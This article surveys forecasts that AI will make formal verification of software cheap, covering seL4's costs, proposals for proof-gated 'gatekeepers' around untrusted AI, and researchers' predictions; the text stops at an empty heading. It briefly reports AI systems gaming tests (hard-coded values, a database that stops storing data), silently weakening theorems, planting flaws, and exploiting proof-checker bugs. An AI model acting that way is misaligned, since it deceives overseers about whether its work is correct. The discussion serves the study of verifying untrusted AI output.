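# Forecasts that AI will make large-scale formal verification cheap

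## What is formal verification, and why has it been expensive?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Testing, by contrast, checks only the inputs that someone tries. Computer scientists have attempted such proofs for operating systems since the 1970s, when a team at the University of California, Los Angeles completed about a fifth of the proofs for a secure version of Unix in five person-years. Verified software now includes an operating system kernel, a C compiler and several cryptographic libraries. Most other software has no proofs, largely because they have taken specialists months or years to write. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers in AI safety and in software verification forecast that language models would soon eliminate most of that labor.

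### A worked example

The C function below copies `n` bytes into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with room for `cap` bytes.

```c
void copy(char *dst, size_t cap, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > cap) return;
    size_t i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        dst[i] = src[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

The early return matters because C does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. Without that line, a call with `n` = 100 and a buffer of 64 bytes would overwrite the 36 bytes after it, and attackers can often use such a mistake to take control of the machine.

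To prove anything about the function, one first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A specification of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not touch, could be: for all values of `n` and `cap`, if `dst` points to at least `cap` bytes that the program may write, and `src` points to at least `n` bytes that it may read, then the function writes only within the first region and reads only within the second. The two conditions on the pointers are assumptions. `copy` cannot check whether its caller has passed good pointers, so whoever verifies the caller has to prove that the assumptions hold.

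On a 64-bit machine `n` can take 2^64 values, so nobody can check the loop by running it on each one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that `i` is at most `n` and `n` is at most `cap`.

- Before the first pass, `i` is 0, so `i` ≤ `n`. The function would already have returned if `n` were greater than `cap`, so `n` ≤ `cap`.
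- The body runs only when `i` < `n`. Adding 1 to `i` therefore leaves it at most `n`, and no statement in the body changes `n` or `cap`, so the invariant still holds after the pass.
- Each write goes to `dst[i]`. Since `i` < `n` and `n` ≤ `cap`, it follows that `i` < `cap`, and the write lands inside the buffer. The read from `src[i]` is safe because `i` < `n`.

Suppose the programmer had written `n > cap + 1` by mistake. The first step of the proof would then fail, because a call with `n` = `cap` + 1 would reach the loop even though `n` ≤ `cap` is false.

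Memory safety is a fairly weak requirement, since a version of `copy` that always returned immediately would satisfy it. Functional correctness is the property that a program computes exactly what its specification says. For `copy`, it would require that whenever `n` ≤ `cap`, the first `n` bytes of `dst` end up equal to the bytes that `src` held at the start, and every other byte stays unchanged. Proving this takes a longer invariant (the first `i` bytes have already been copied) and a new assumption that the two regions do not overlap, since otherwise a write could change a source byte before the loop read it. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022), an account of commercial verification work, makes the same distinction: a safety violation might let an attacker run an exploit on the host, while a functional correctness failure might mean that the encryption itself is wrong.

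### What a proof rests on

The second step above used the fact that writing to `dst[i]` cannot change `n`. Using that fact in a proof requires a mathematical description of what C programs do. Such a description of a program, its language or the machine it runs on is called a formal model. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, built one for the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Their model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes, and each pointer access requires a proof that the pointer is valid in specific ways, such as not being null. They also banned the kernel's programmers from taking the address of a local variable, so that the model could keep local variables separate from the rest of memory. In `copy`, that separation is why a write through `dst` cannot change `n` during the loop.

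A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects a finished proof by testing every step against the rules of logic. It tests a proof the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay on AI-written proofs, traces the idea to Automath, a 1967 formal language with its own checker.

Two families of tools help people produce proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person writes the proof step by step. For `copy`, they would state the invariant, split the argument into the three cases above, and tell the tool how to prove each one. With an automated verifier such as Dafny or Verus, the person instead writes the specification and the invariant as annotations in the source code, and the tool passes the remaining steps to a solver, a program that decides certain kinds of logical formula without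 guidance. A solver would prove the inequalities in `copy` immediately. Klein and colleagues chose a proof assistant for seL4 because proof assistants are not limited to particular properties or to small, finite sets of states.

Automation reduces the labour but doesn't remove it. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) studied experts at work and found that they spent around 60% of their time in Verus writing proof. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports a maximum of three lines of annotation per line of code for Microsoft's Hyper-V, which the company's partners checked with an automated verifier.

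The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For `copy`, this includes the specification, the formal model of C, the proof checker, the compiler and the processor. The seL4 team later removed the compiler from its trusted base by proving that the compiled binary matches the C. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. If such a device is faulty, it could corrupt the buffer in `copy` even if the loop is correct.

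The record suggests that problems in verified systems come from such assumptions. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar pattern in a compression library that AI agents had written and proved in Lean. About 105 million runs on machine-generated input revealed no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did reveal a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime it depends on and a crash in an unverified file parser. Proof checkers can also have flaws, such as one fixed in July 2026 through which a malicious program could get Lean to accept a false theorem (Lean, 2026). For most projects, such a flaw is much less of a concern than a wrong assumption about hardware.

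### The human baseline

seL4 remains the usual yardstick for what a large proof costs when people write it. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and by 2009 its proof had taken about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts this to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

Those ratios overstate the work a second kernel would take. According to Klein and colleagues, about 9 of the 20 person-years went into research and reusable tooling: a formal treatment of C, proof automation, extensions to Isabelle, and libraries. Proving this particular kernel took the other 11, or a little over a quarter of a working day per line, and the team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take 6. The 200,000 lines also include frameworks and generated proofs; the two main proofs account for about 165,000. However,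 the ratios would be higher if they counted only the C code actually verified. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts that at 7,500 lines, because the proof left out the start-up code.

Smaller projects took less work, but still person-months or person-years. CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Engineers at the verification company Galois needed roughly nine person-months for two cryptographic algorithms in an Amazon library. *Verifying the Rust standard library* (Cook et al.) cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems, which found that even the largest efforts covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines and needed dedicated experts for several person-years. These figures are for human work without AI and no longer describe the state of the art. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware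 level* (2026) reports that AI agents have since helped to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days.

### Where the money goes

The cost of verification has five parts: modelling, specifying, proving, checking and maintaining. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) includes a table of the effort spent on seL4, which allows rough estimates of most of these parts.

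Modelling means formally describing the language, the program and the machine. The 9 person-years of reusable work on seL4 include its model of C, but the table does not separate that model from the proof tools. Later projects can often reuse a model, though new hardware or a new language may require a new one. Amazon verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, against a description of its own Graviton5 processor. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article on the project, attributes much of the project's quarter of a million lines of Isabelle to specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties.

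In the seL4 accounts, specification took only about 3% of the 20 person-years. The top-level specification took about four person-months, and a more detailed one, which the team translated automatically from a prototype, took another three. The first stage of proof then forced some 300 changes to the top-level specification and 200 to the detailed one, around half of them because of design bugs. The time for those changes was presumably counted as proving. It is also hard to say when a specification is finished. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no proof can establish that a specification captures them all.

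Of the 11 person-years spent on the proof, eight went into showing that the detailed design matched the top-level specification, and just under three into showing that the C code matched the design. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first stage. They play the same role as `i` ≤ `n` in the copy function, but they concern the whole kernel. One kind requires every link in a doubly linked list to have a matching link back, and the team had to show that no kernel operation breaks it. There were more than 150 invariants, and many depended on one another.

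This interdependence helps explain why effort grows faster than size. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, summarises two analyses of seL4. One found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the property proved, and the other found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, they imply that doubling the size of a specification roughly quadruples the work. Heiser points out that if verifying a specification of size n takes about n² units of effort, splitting it into k independent modules reduces this to k × (n/k)², or n²/k. This is an optimistic bound, since the modules also need specifications for their interfaces, and a kernel like seL4 has too many interlocking functions to split this way.

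Part of checking is automatic. The seL4 team re-runs its proofs after every code change to see which parts of the proof the change has broken. People must also read the specification, the model and the assumptions to judge whether they are the right ones. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue shared between several threads. Before a proof can start, someone must decide whether memory allocation can fail and which operations happen in a single step. A checker will accept a proof built on wrong decisions. The seL4 effort table has no entry for this human work.

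Maintenance means repairing a proof when the program changes, and the effort depends far more on which parts of the program a change affects than on its length. Klein and colleagues found that local optimisations took little work to re-verify. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. But a change to less than 5% of the code, which altered how the kernel creates and deletes access rights, broke many invariants and took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The proofs have also grown, from 200,000 lines in 2009 to well over a million by 2026. However, verified code needs almost no bug fixes, which are a large part of ordinary maintenance.

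### When verification pays

Verifying a program is worthwhile when its cost is below the expected cost of the bugs the proof would rule out. A proof rules out only the bugs that its specification covers. For example, a memory-safety proof of `copy` rules out overflows but not copying the wrong bytes. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, verification has cost more than the bugs it would have prevented, though he expects AI to change that.

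The figures support his view for ordinary software. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4, kernel and proof together, at $362 per line, and estimated $127 per line for a repeat on a new kernel. Even at the lower rate, a million-line program would cost $127 million before any allowance for quadratic growth. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on top of seL4, judges the original cost too high for most systems. For very demanding buyers, though, seL4 was arguably a bargain, because the industry's rule of thumb for a high level of security certification was $1,000 per line, and certification gives less assurance than a proof. Many products can also share one kernel, and seL4 now runs in mass-produced electric cars. Heiser thinks that effort on this scale makes sense only for software that so many others can reuse.

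The developer decides whether to verify software, but Kleppmann notes that users bear much of the cost of bugs, which economists call a negative externality. If a developer bears only a share s of the loss B from bugs and considers only its own interests, it will verify only when the cost of verification, V, is less than sB. Suppose, with invented figures, that a library would cost $1 million to verify and that its bugs will cost $5 million, of which $200,000 falls on its developer. Verification would save $4 million overall but leave the developer $800,000 worse off. V would have to fall below $200,000 for the developer to have a financial reason of its own to verify the library.

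## What have AI safety researchers predicted?

AI safety researchers expect AI systems to write programs and recommend actions that people cannot check by reading. Several have proposed requiring an AI to supply a machine-checked proof with its output. This would be impractical if specialists had to spend months writing each proof, so advocates have predicted that AI will do most of the proving, though they have seldom said by when.

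### Why the proposals depend on cheap proof

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a new version of `copy` and has no reason to trust the result. The system could have made a mistake or, in the case that most worries safety researchers, deliberately planted a flaw. The company can write the specification itself and require a proof that the code meets it. If the checker accepts the proof, the company must still trust the specification, the formal model of C and the checker, but not the AI. Software delivered with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis.

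Proofs are much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics with a proof checker only 300 lines long. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length, but the time this checker needs grows only linearly.

Somebody still has to find the proof, and people cannot write proofs as fast as an AI can write code. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take six person-years of proof work. At that rate, an AI that produced one kernel-sized program a day would keep about 2,200 specialists busy full time. People would then have to choose between using unproved code and slowing the AI to the speed of the human provers.

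Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI. They do not think expense alone would defeat this plan, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They see speed as the difficulty, because seL4 took what they call "gargantuan effort", and they conclude that AI must build such systems rapidly and at scale.

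A hostile AI also changes which parts of the trusted base are most worrying. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Such a flaw is a minor concern for most software projects, but a serious one when the AI writing the proof may be looking for it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore allow AI to write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

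### Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that it would "soon be technically feasible" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies human requirements. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

They divided the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. By 2023 machine learning had overtaken people at discovering algorithms for many tasks, such as translation. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to spot omissions. Their forecast therefore concerns the code and the proof, which they considered the hard parts.

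Tegmark and Omohundro drew their main evidence from mathematics. In 2020 an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. This was rapid progress, but people had already stated and proved these theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro had no comparable figure for software, where a prover often has to invent loop invariants as well as the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that AI could shorten the search by splitting a proof into parts. With two possible symbols at each position, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible proofs of length 40. Finding two proofs of length 20 requires searching only 2 × 2^20, or about 2.1 million. This saving depends on knowing the right lemma at which to split the proof. They expected finding it to be feasible because good programmers divide their programs into functions and have an informal argument for why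 each one works. That is plausible for much ordinary code, but less so for a kernel such as seL4, which has many interdependent invariants.

The paper also argues, from Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that computers have finitely many states, that an attacker can violate any safety property that has no proof. This gives defenders a reason to demand proofs, but it doesn't help predict their cost, because the theorem guarantees that a proof exists without limiting its length.

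The paper cautiously forecasts that, if trends continued, people "may soon routinely use AI" to prove properties of programs much faster and better than was possible in 2023. It acknowledges that AI able to verify code without help did not yet exist, but adds that "we are hopeful that it will soon be available". It lists the full automation of formal verification among the challenge problems it invites readers to work on, but gives no year. It notes that users of Dafny still had to add loop invariants and arguments that a program terminates. This suggests that full automation could be tested by whether people need to supply anything beyond the specification.

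### Two proposals from 2024

In February 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, published the founding thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI and its use in, for example, a power grid. It would work as follows:

1. Experts and AI models together write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. People review every change.
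2. Developers train the AI system that will control the grid, in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that, from every starting condition the model allows, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof. The controller goes into use only if the checker accepts it.

One of Dalrymple's example specifications allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The models that help write such specifications would have roughly human ability, because people have to rely on their advice. The AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable than humans and entirely opaque, because the checker would catch its errors.

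Dalrymple set the programme a demonstration to achieve rather than a cost target. By its end, an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee was to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field. In the thesis, Dalrymple also argued that rival companies and states might agree to use powerful AI only inside such safeguards if the approach could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple presented these as conditions for an agreement and did not predict that either would hold.

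In May 2024, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification. Critics doubt that a formal model can match the physical world closely enough, and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* focuses on the gaps between specification, implementation and reality.

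Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. They concede that strong guarantees have taken a great deal of specialised labour, even for simple properties of software.

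Their forecast is that AI may be able to do much of this labour at a near-expert level before it reaches ASL-4, the point on Anthropic's scale of AI risk that roughly corresponds to human-level ability. The order matters for safety: developers would have the tool for controlling very capable AI before they had the very capable AI. They outline a way of training such a prover:

- Language models read the existing literature in mathematics and computer science and translate its statements into a formal language, a process called autoformalisation.
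- A second model tries to prove the translated statements, and the checker tests each attempt.
- Each accepted proof becomes training data for the prover. If the proved statement is also useful for proving others, as its informal original was, it counts as a correct translation and helps to train the translator.

The system would know only mathematics and computer science and would act only on a theorem prover, which the authors think would limit any tendency to seek power. Researchers had already built early versions of several components, which, the authors write, "suggests that a full solution may be realizable in the coming years". The way the design judges translations is a weak point, since a translated statement can be provable and useful without saying what its author meant.

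Two of the paper's eight examples concern ordinary software. In one, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, with a proof that the two versions behave alike. In the other, which is closer to large-scale verification, an AI "software engineer" works out what an old program was meant to do, agrees on a specification with the people who depend on it, and writes a verified replacement. The paper presents this as a way to remove many of the weaknesses that attackers exploit in existing infrastructure, but does not say when it might be possible.

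They also argue that specifications and proof methods can be reused, whereas testing has to start again with each new AI system, so the marginal cost of verifying another system "could likely" be much lower. The seL4 figures suggest that reuse lowers the cost only by a modest factor, and any larger saving would have to come from AI doing the proofs.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to hold a competition to fund a team that would develop AI systems specialised for the gatekeeper workflow. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same pattern. A dedicated team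 now seemed far less valuable, because many of the necessary capabilities would probably "come online soon by default".

The statement is no more precise than the earlier ones, but ARIA acted on it by moving £18 million from training models to building tools for them to use. Of the forecasts here, this comes closest to a public bet, because if general-purpose models had failed to improve, ARIA would have had tools that no model could use well.

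Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, had shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers. Dalrymple said AI "may" make it possible to do this at scale, faster and more cheaply. ARIA would also release its tools openly so that AI companies could train models with them. If they did, the programme would help make Dalrymple's forecast come true. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker gives a training signal that is harder to cheat.

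Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a second version of *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann said the programme was changing because AI was progressing quickly and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would instead help society withstand AI-related threats, beginning with cyberattacks. Ammann also restated the problem, saying that AI agents could write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it had not kept pace.

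The new thesis treats cheaper verification as an ambition. It defines success by the programme's finish at the end of 2027 as convincing demonstrations on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. A general fall in the cost of verification would come later, through the work of others. Ammann expects AI tools to change how proof effort grows with the size of a system, but calls it hard to forecast how far the frontier will move, and the document leaves open where it will stand in 2026 and 2027. Between 2024 and 2026 the programme became more confident about AI but did not commit to a date for cheap proof.

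Ammann's plans also qualify the claim that checking takes little effort. Existing proof tools suit human users, who submit proofs one at a time. With many agents working at once, a checker that handles steps in sequence could delay them all, so ARIA wants one that runs in parallel, close to the models. People will also have to audit more specifications and assumptions than before, because the errors that matter will increasingly lie there as AI takes over the proofs.

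ARIA also opened a call for cybersecurity projects that asks teams to build production-grade components with machine-checked proofs of their main properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the call's premise: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The paper's author works with colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland on Keystone, a funded project that aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in this software could cut off the service or expose one customer's queries to another customer on the same processor.

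### Forecasts with nearer dates

The boldest prediction is that there will be verified compilers, a verified Linux kernel and verified major chips by 2027. An aggregator's summary attributes it to the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who called for much more ambitious software verification in June 2026, alongside a survey of formal methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving. The summary may have turned a goal into a prediction, so it deserves less weight than forecasts in researchers' own words.

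The three targets also need definitions before anyone can judge them. A verified C compiler, CompCert, has existed for years, so the prediction presumably concerns the compilers that most programmers use. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as the verified part of seL4. Proving that its core never misuses memory would be very different from proving that the whole kernel, including its many device drivers, does what it should. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that chip designers were already using automated solvers routinely by 2000, so a verified chip could mean anything from a few checked circuits to a complete processor.

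Other groups have made weaker claims about what AI could do, which would remain true even if the cost of verification never fell. Atlas Computing's undated paper *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI "could" allow widespread verification of critical infrastructure "in years not decades". *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, argues that coding agents may make verification practical at scale and reduce its cost, and ranks the subject ninth in importance.

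The table sorts the forecasts by how firmly researchers committed to them. Few researchers said what would count as success, so the last column is partly inference.

| Forecast | Kind of statement | Time given | What would fulfil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023 | Hope, based on a trend | "Soon" | People supply only the specification; AI returns infrastructure software with proofs |
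| Dalrymple, February 2024 | Condition for an agreement | Under 15 years | Verified safeguards reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, May 2024 | Tentative forecast | "The coming years" | An AI below human level does most of an expert's proof work |
| ARIA, November 2025 | Expectation, backed by £18 million | "Soon" | General-purpose models can use the proof tools without special training |
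| Ammann, May 2026 | Programme goal | End of 2027 | Verified components that real users can compare with existing ones |
| Atlas Computing, undated | Conditional claim | "Years not decades" | Widespread verification of critical infrastructure |
| Irving, June 2026 | Dated forecast, known second-hand | 2027 | Published proofs for widely used compilers, Linux and major chips |

Individual projects may provide clearer tests than the forecasts do. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* mentions Signal Shot, in which the Beneficial AI Foundation aims to verify the Rust code of the messaging service Signal in Lean. Completing it would not by itself show that proof had become cheap, since specialists have verified cryptographic code by hand, as Galois did for Amazon. To show that, the project would need to publish its staff hours, the cost of running the models, and a list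 of the properties proved.

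## What have software verification researchers predicted?

Software verification researchers focus more on the labour that proofs require than on hostile AI. Several expect language models to take over most of that labour. Others accept that proofs will take less work but doubt that this will matter for most software, because few programs have requirements that anyone could state precisely.

### Proof in place of code review

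In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that formal verification would move from the fringe of software engineering into the mainstream. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. By then, coding assistants had become fairly good at writing proofs in several languages, though they still needed a specialist to guide them. Kleppmann thought it was "not hard to extrapolate" to full automation "in the next few years".

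Kleppmann also expects AI to increase the demand for proofs. As models write more code, people will have more to review, and he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than rely on human review. Programmers could then ignore the code, as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. But they can ignore machine code because they can read and write the source code it comes from. In Kleppmann's comparison, the specification takes the place of the source code, so programmers would need to be about as comfortable with specifications as they are with code.

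Language models often make things up, but Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses for them because invented steps do no harm there. Suppose a model is proving `copy` safe and generates a step in which `n` never exceeds `cap`, without using the early return. The checker rejects the step, and the model uses the error message to try again. The invented step wastes some time but never gets into the finished proof.

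Proof checking protects the steps of a proof, but not the statement being proved. A developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq warns in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier. A model could, for example, prove `copy` correct under the extra assumption that `n` is 0, and the checker would accept the proof. Somebody therefore has to compare the final theorem with the one they asked for. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, similarly advises readers of AI-written mathematics to treat Lean's approval as important evidence, but to run further tests before relying on it. In many cases, including the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

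A flaw in the checker itself is easier to guard against. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in an October 2026 interview with Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users can export a Lean proof and run it through several independent checkers. Two of these are verified, and a third verified checker is in progress.

Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will shift to specifications, but he thinks writing one is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 project partly supports this, since specification took about 3% of the effort, but the proof then led to hundreds of corrections. He expects AI to help translate between formal and ordinary language and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable, which researchers have since begun to test. He suspects that the limiting factor will soon be culture, because programmers will take time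 to realise that verification has become practical.

### Galois: from one trial to a programme

In 2025 Mike Dodds, a researcher at Galois, tried Claude Code on a large proof job in Lean. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs tools and reacts to their output over many steps. Dodds had already tried models trained specifically to prove Lean theorems, and they had not helped much. Proving a single theorem was only a small part of his work. He also had to choose definitions, split large theorems into lemmas, work out why Lean had rejected something, and often rewrite earlier definitions as a result. He reports in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that an agent built for software engineering could handle all of these tasks.

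Dodds had the agent formalise *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, a 2009 paper he had co-written but whose details he had mostly forgotten. The paper presents a logic for multithreaded programs, in which permissions control what each thread may do. Dodds started with an empty project and told the agent to turn the paper into plain text, write a plan, and carry it out in stages. In each stage, the agent stated the theorems with placeholder proofs, then replaced the placeholders. Dodds wrote almost no Lean himself. When he published his account, the agent had completed about half the plan in 2,535 lines of Lean, of which about 1,232 were proof.

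Within a stage, the agent could run Lean, read the errors and revise its work until Lean accepted it. It rarely got a large, complex task right the first time. Usually its first attempt was roughly right and needed another round or two with Dodds, who described himself as its project manager. Fairly often it got stuck and kept trying nearly identical fixes, especially after a change to a core definition.

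The worst failures were rare. The agent would misunderstand a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, write the misunderstanding into its comments, and later rely on those comments. Dodds needed his own expertise to find and fix these mistakes, and he thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. This is one expert's estimate, since he did not do the project both ways. He also trusted the result less than an expert's work. Lean had checked the theorems but could not check whether the definitions matched the paper.

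Dodds nevertheless predicted a future in which theorem proving is "cheap, abundant, and automatic". He pointed to METR's finding that AI agents could complete longer and longer tasks, and to how noticeably the agent improved when he installed just one package, which let it inspect the state of a proof. If the trend continued, he wrote, models might "soon" match human experts.

The CertiRocq developer's experience suggests that the agents improved quickly. In February 2026 Claude Code, running a newer model, proved one step of the compiler correct in about four days and 7,800 lines. The developer had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. This time the developer wrote no proof code, but explained the reasoning in the few places where the agent got stuck. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because it could adapt the earlier proof.

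By 2026 Galois was arguing for formal verification on security grounds. Mozilla had used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argued that attackers would use such models too, and that an attacker needs only one bug while a defender must find them all. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, and Galois now said that AI could automate the hardest and slowest parts of producing one. However, Mozilla's result also shows that defenders can now fix many bugs without proofs.

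Galois has been more cautious about what models can already do. In *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, it warns that models may be repeating proofs from their training data, so researchers need private test problems that no model has seen. Galois is building a set of these problems, called Metron, with funding from ARIA because it thinks existing tests rely too heavily on textbook examples.

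Galois has also set up a direct test of the forecast. In *High Voltage*, a project funded by the research organisation RAND, Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. will try to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys for an encrypted connection. Galois will work in Rocq and Math, Inc. in Lean. They aim to prove that the code is memory safe and follows its protocol, and to do so in days or weeks instead of person-years. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, 1,200 lines would take about one and a half person-years, so finishing in two person-weeks would cut the work roughly fortyfold. Galois would call the project a success even if it produced only a list of obstacles, but that result would count against the forecast.

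### De Moura: proofs that speed up programming

De Moura has a stake in the outcome, as a senior scientist at Amazon Web Services and chief architect at the nonprofit that develops Lean. His February 2026 essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, discusses a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux, but nobody had verified it. De Moura notes that it hard-codes values to satisfy its tests, which a proof of correctness would not allow.

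His main evidence that models can write such proofs is an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean. It ran the original's tests on the new version and then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, according to a conference's write-up of a talk (AI Engineer, 2026). The theorem applies only to inputs smaller than 1 GiB, a limit missing from the plain-language requirement. De Moura attributes the limit to a shortcut in the proof and expects better models to avoid such shortcuts.

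De Moura concluded that the barrier to verified software was no longer AI ability but the quality of proof tools and libraries. A single library, zlib, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It has a clear published specification and handles its data in sequence, and de Moura himself calls it simpler than a database or a distributed system.

De Moura also claims that proofs can speed up AI programming. Engineers often leave slow code alone because they do not fully understand why it works. If an agent has to prove that each new version computes the same result as the old one, it can try bold changes without anyone inspecting them. He called these "optimizations for free" in *Creator of Lean*, an interview with The Peterman Post. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026), Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing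 the data, and still passed the tests. Requiring a proof would have blocked that change if someone had specified that the data must be stored.

Morrison's agents optimised the Lean version of zlib in this way, re-checking the proof after each change. Lorica reports that in one benchmark the Lean version compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Other highly optimised libraries were faster still, and the Lean version used more memory. The benchmark shows that agents can improve code while keeping it proved, but not that the proofs saved time, because it compares the finished libraries and not how long the agents took to write them.

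De Moura also predicts savings beyond proof writing. If proofs cost almost nothing, he expects qualifying the low-level code that runs machine learning on new hardware to take hours instead of months. Certifying aircraft, cars and medical devices could take weeks instead of years, though regulators would first have to accept proofs in place of much of the evidence they now require. He also expects AI to repair proofs when programs change, and once had it rewrite someone else's proofs that he did not understand. If that works on large systems, it would reduce the work of maintaining proofs, which took a person-year for one change to seL4.

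De Moura predicted dramatic change over the following three to five years. He expected costs to keep falling because the leading AI companies had only recently begun training models seriously for formal proof. He also thinks machines are well suited to software proofs, because the statements are large but the proofs are shallow. The essay ends by describing a "verified stack", in which developers rebuild cryptography, databases, compilers and other basic software with proofs. Byron Cook of AWS and Kathleen Fisher of RAND discuss a similar "great software rewrite" in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

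### Why cheap proofs might change little

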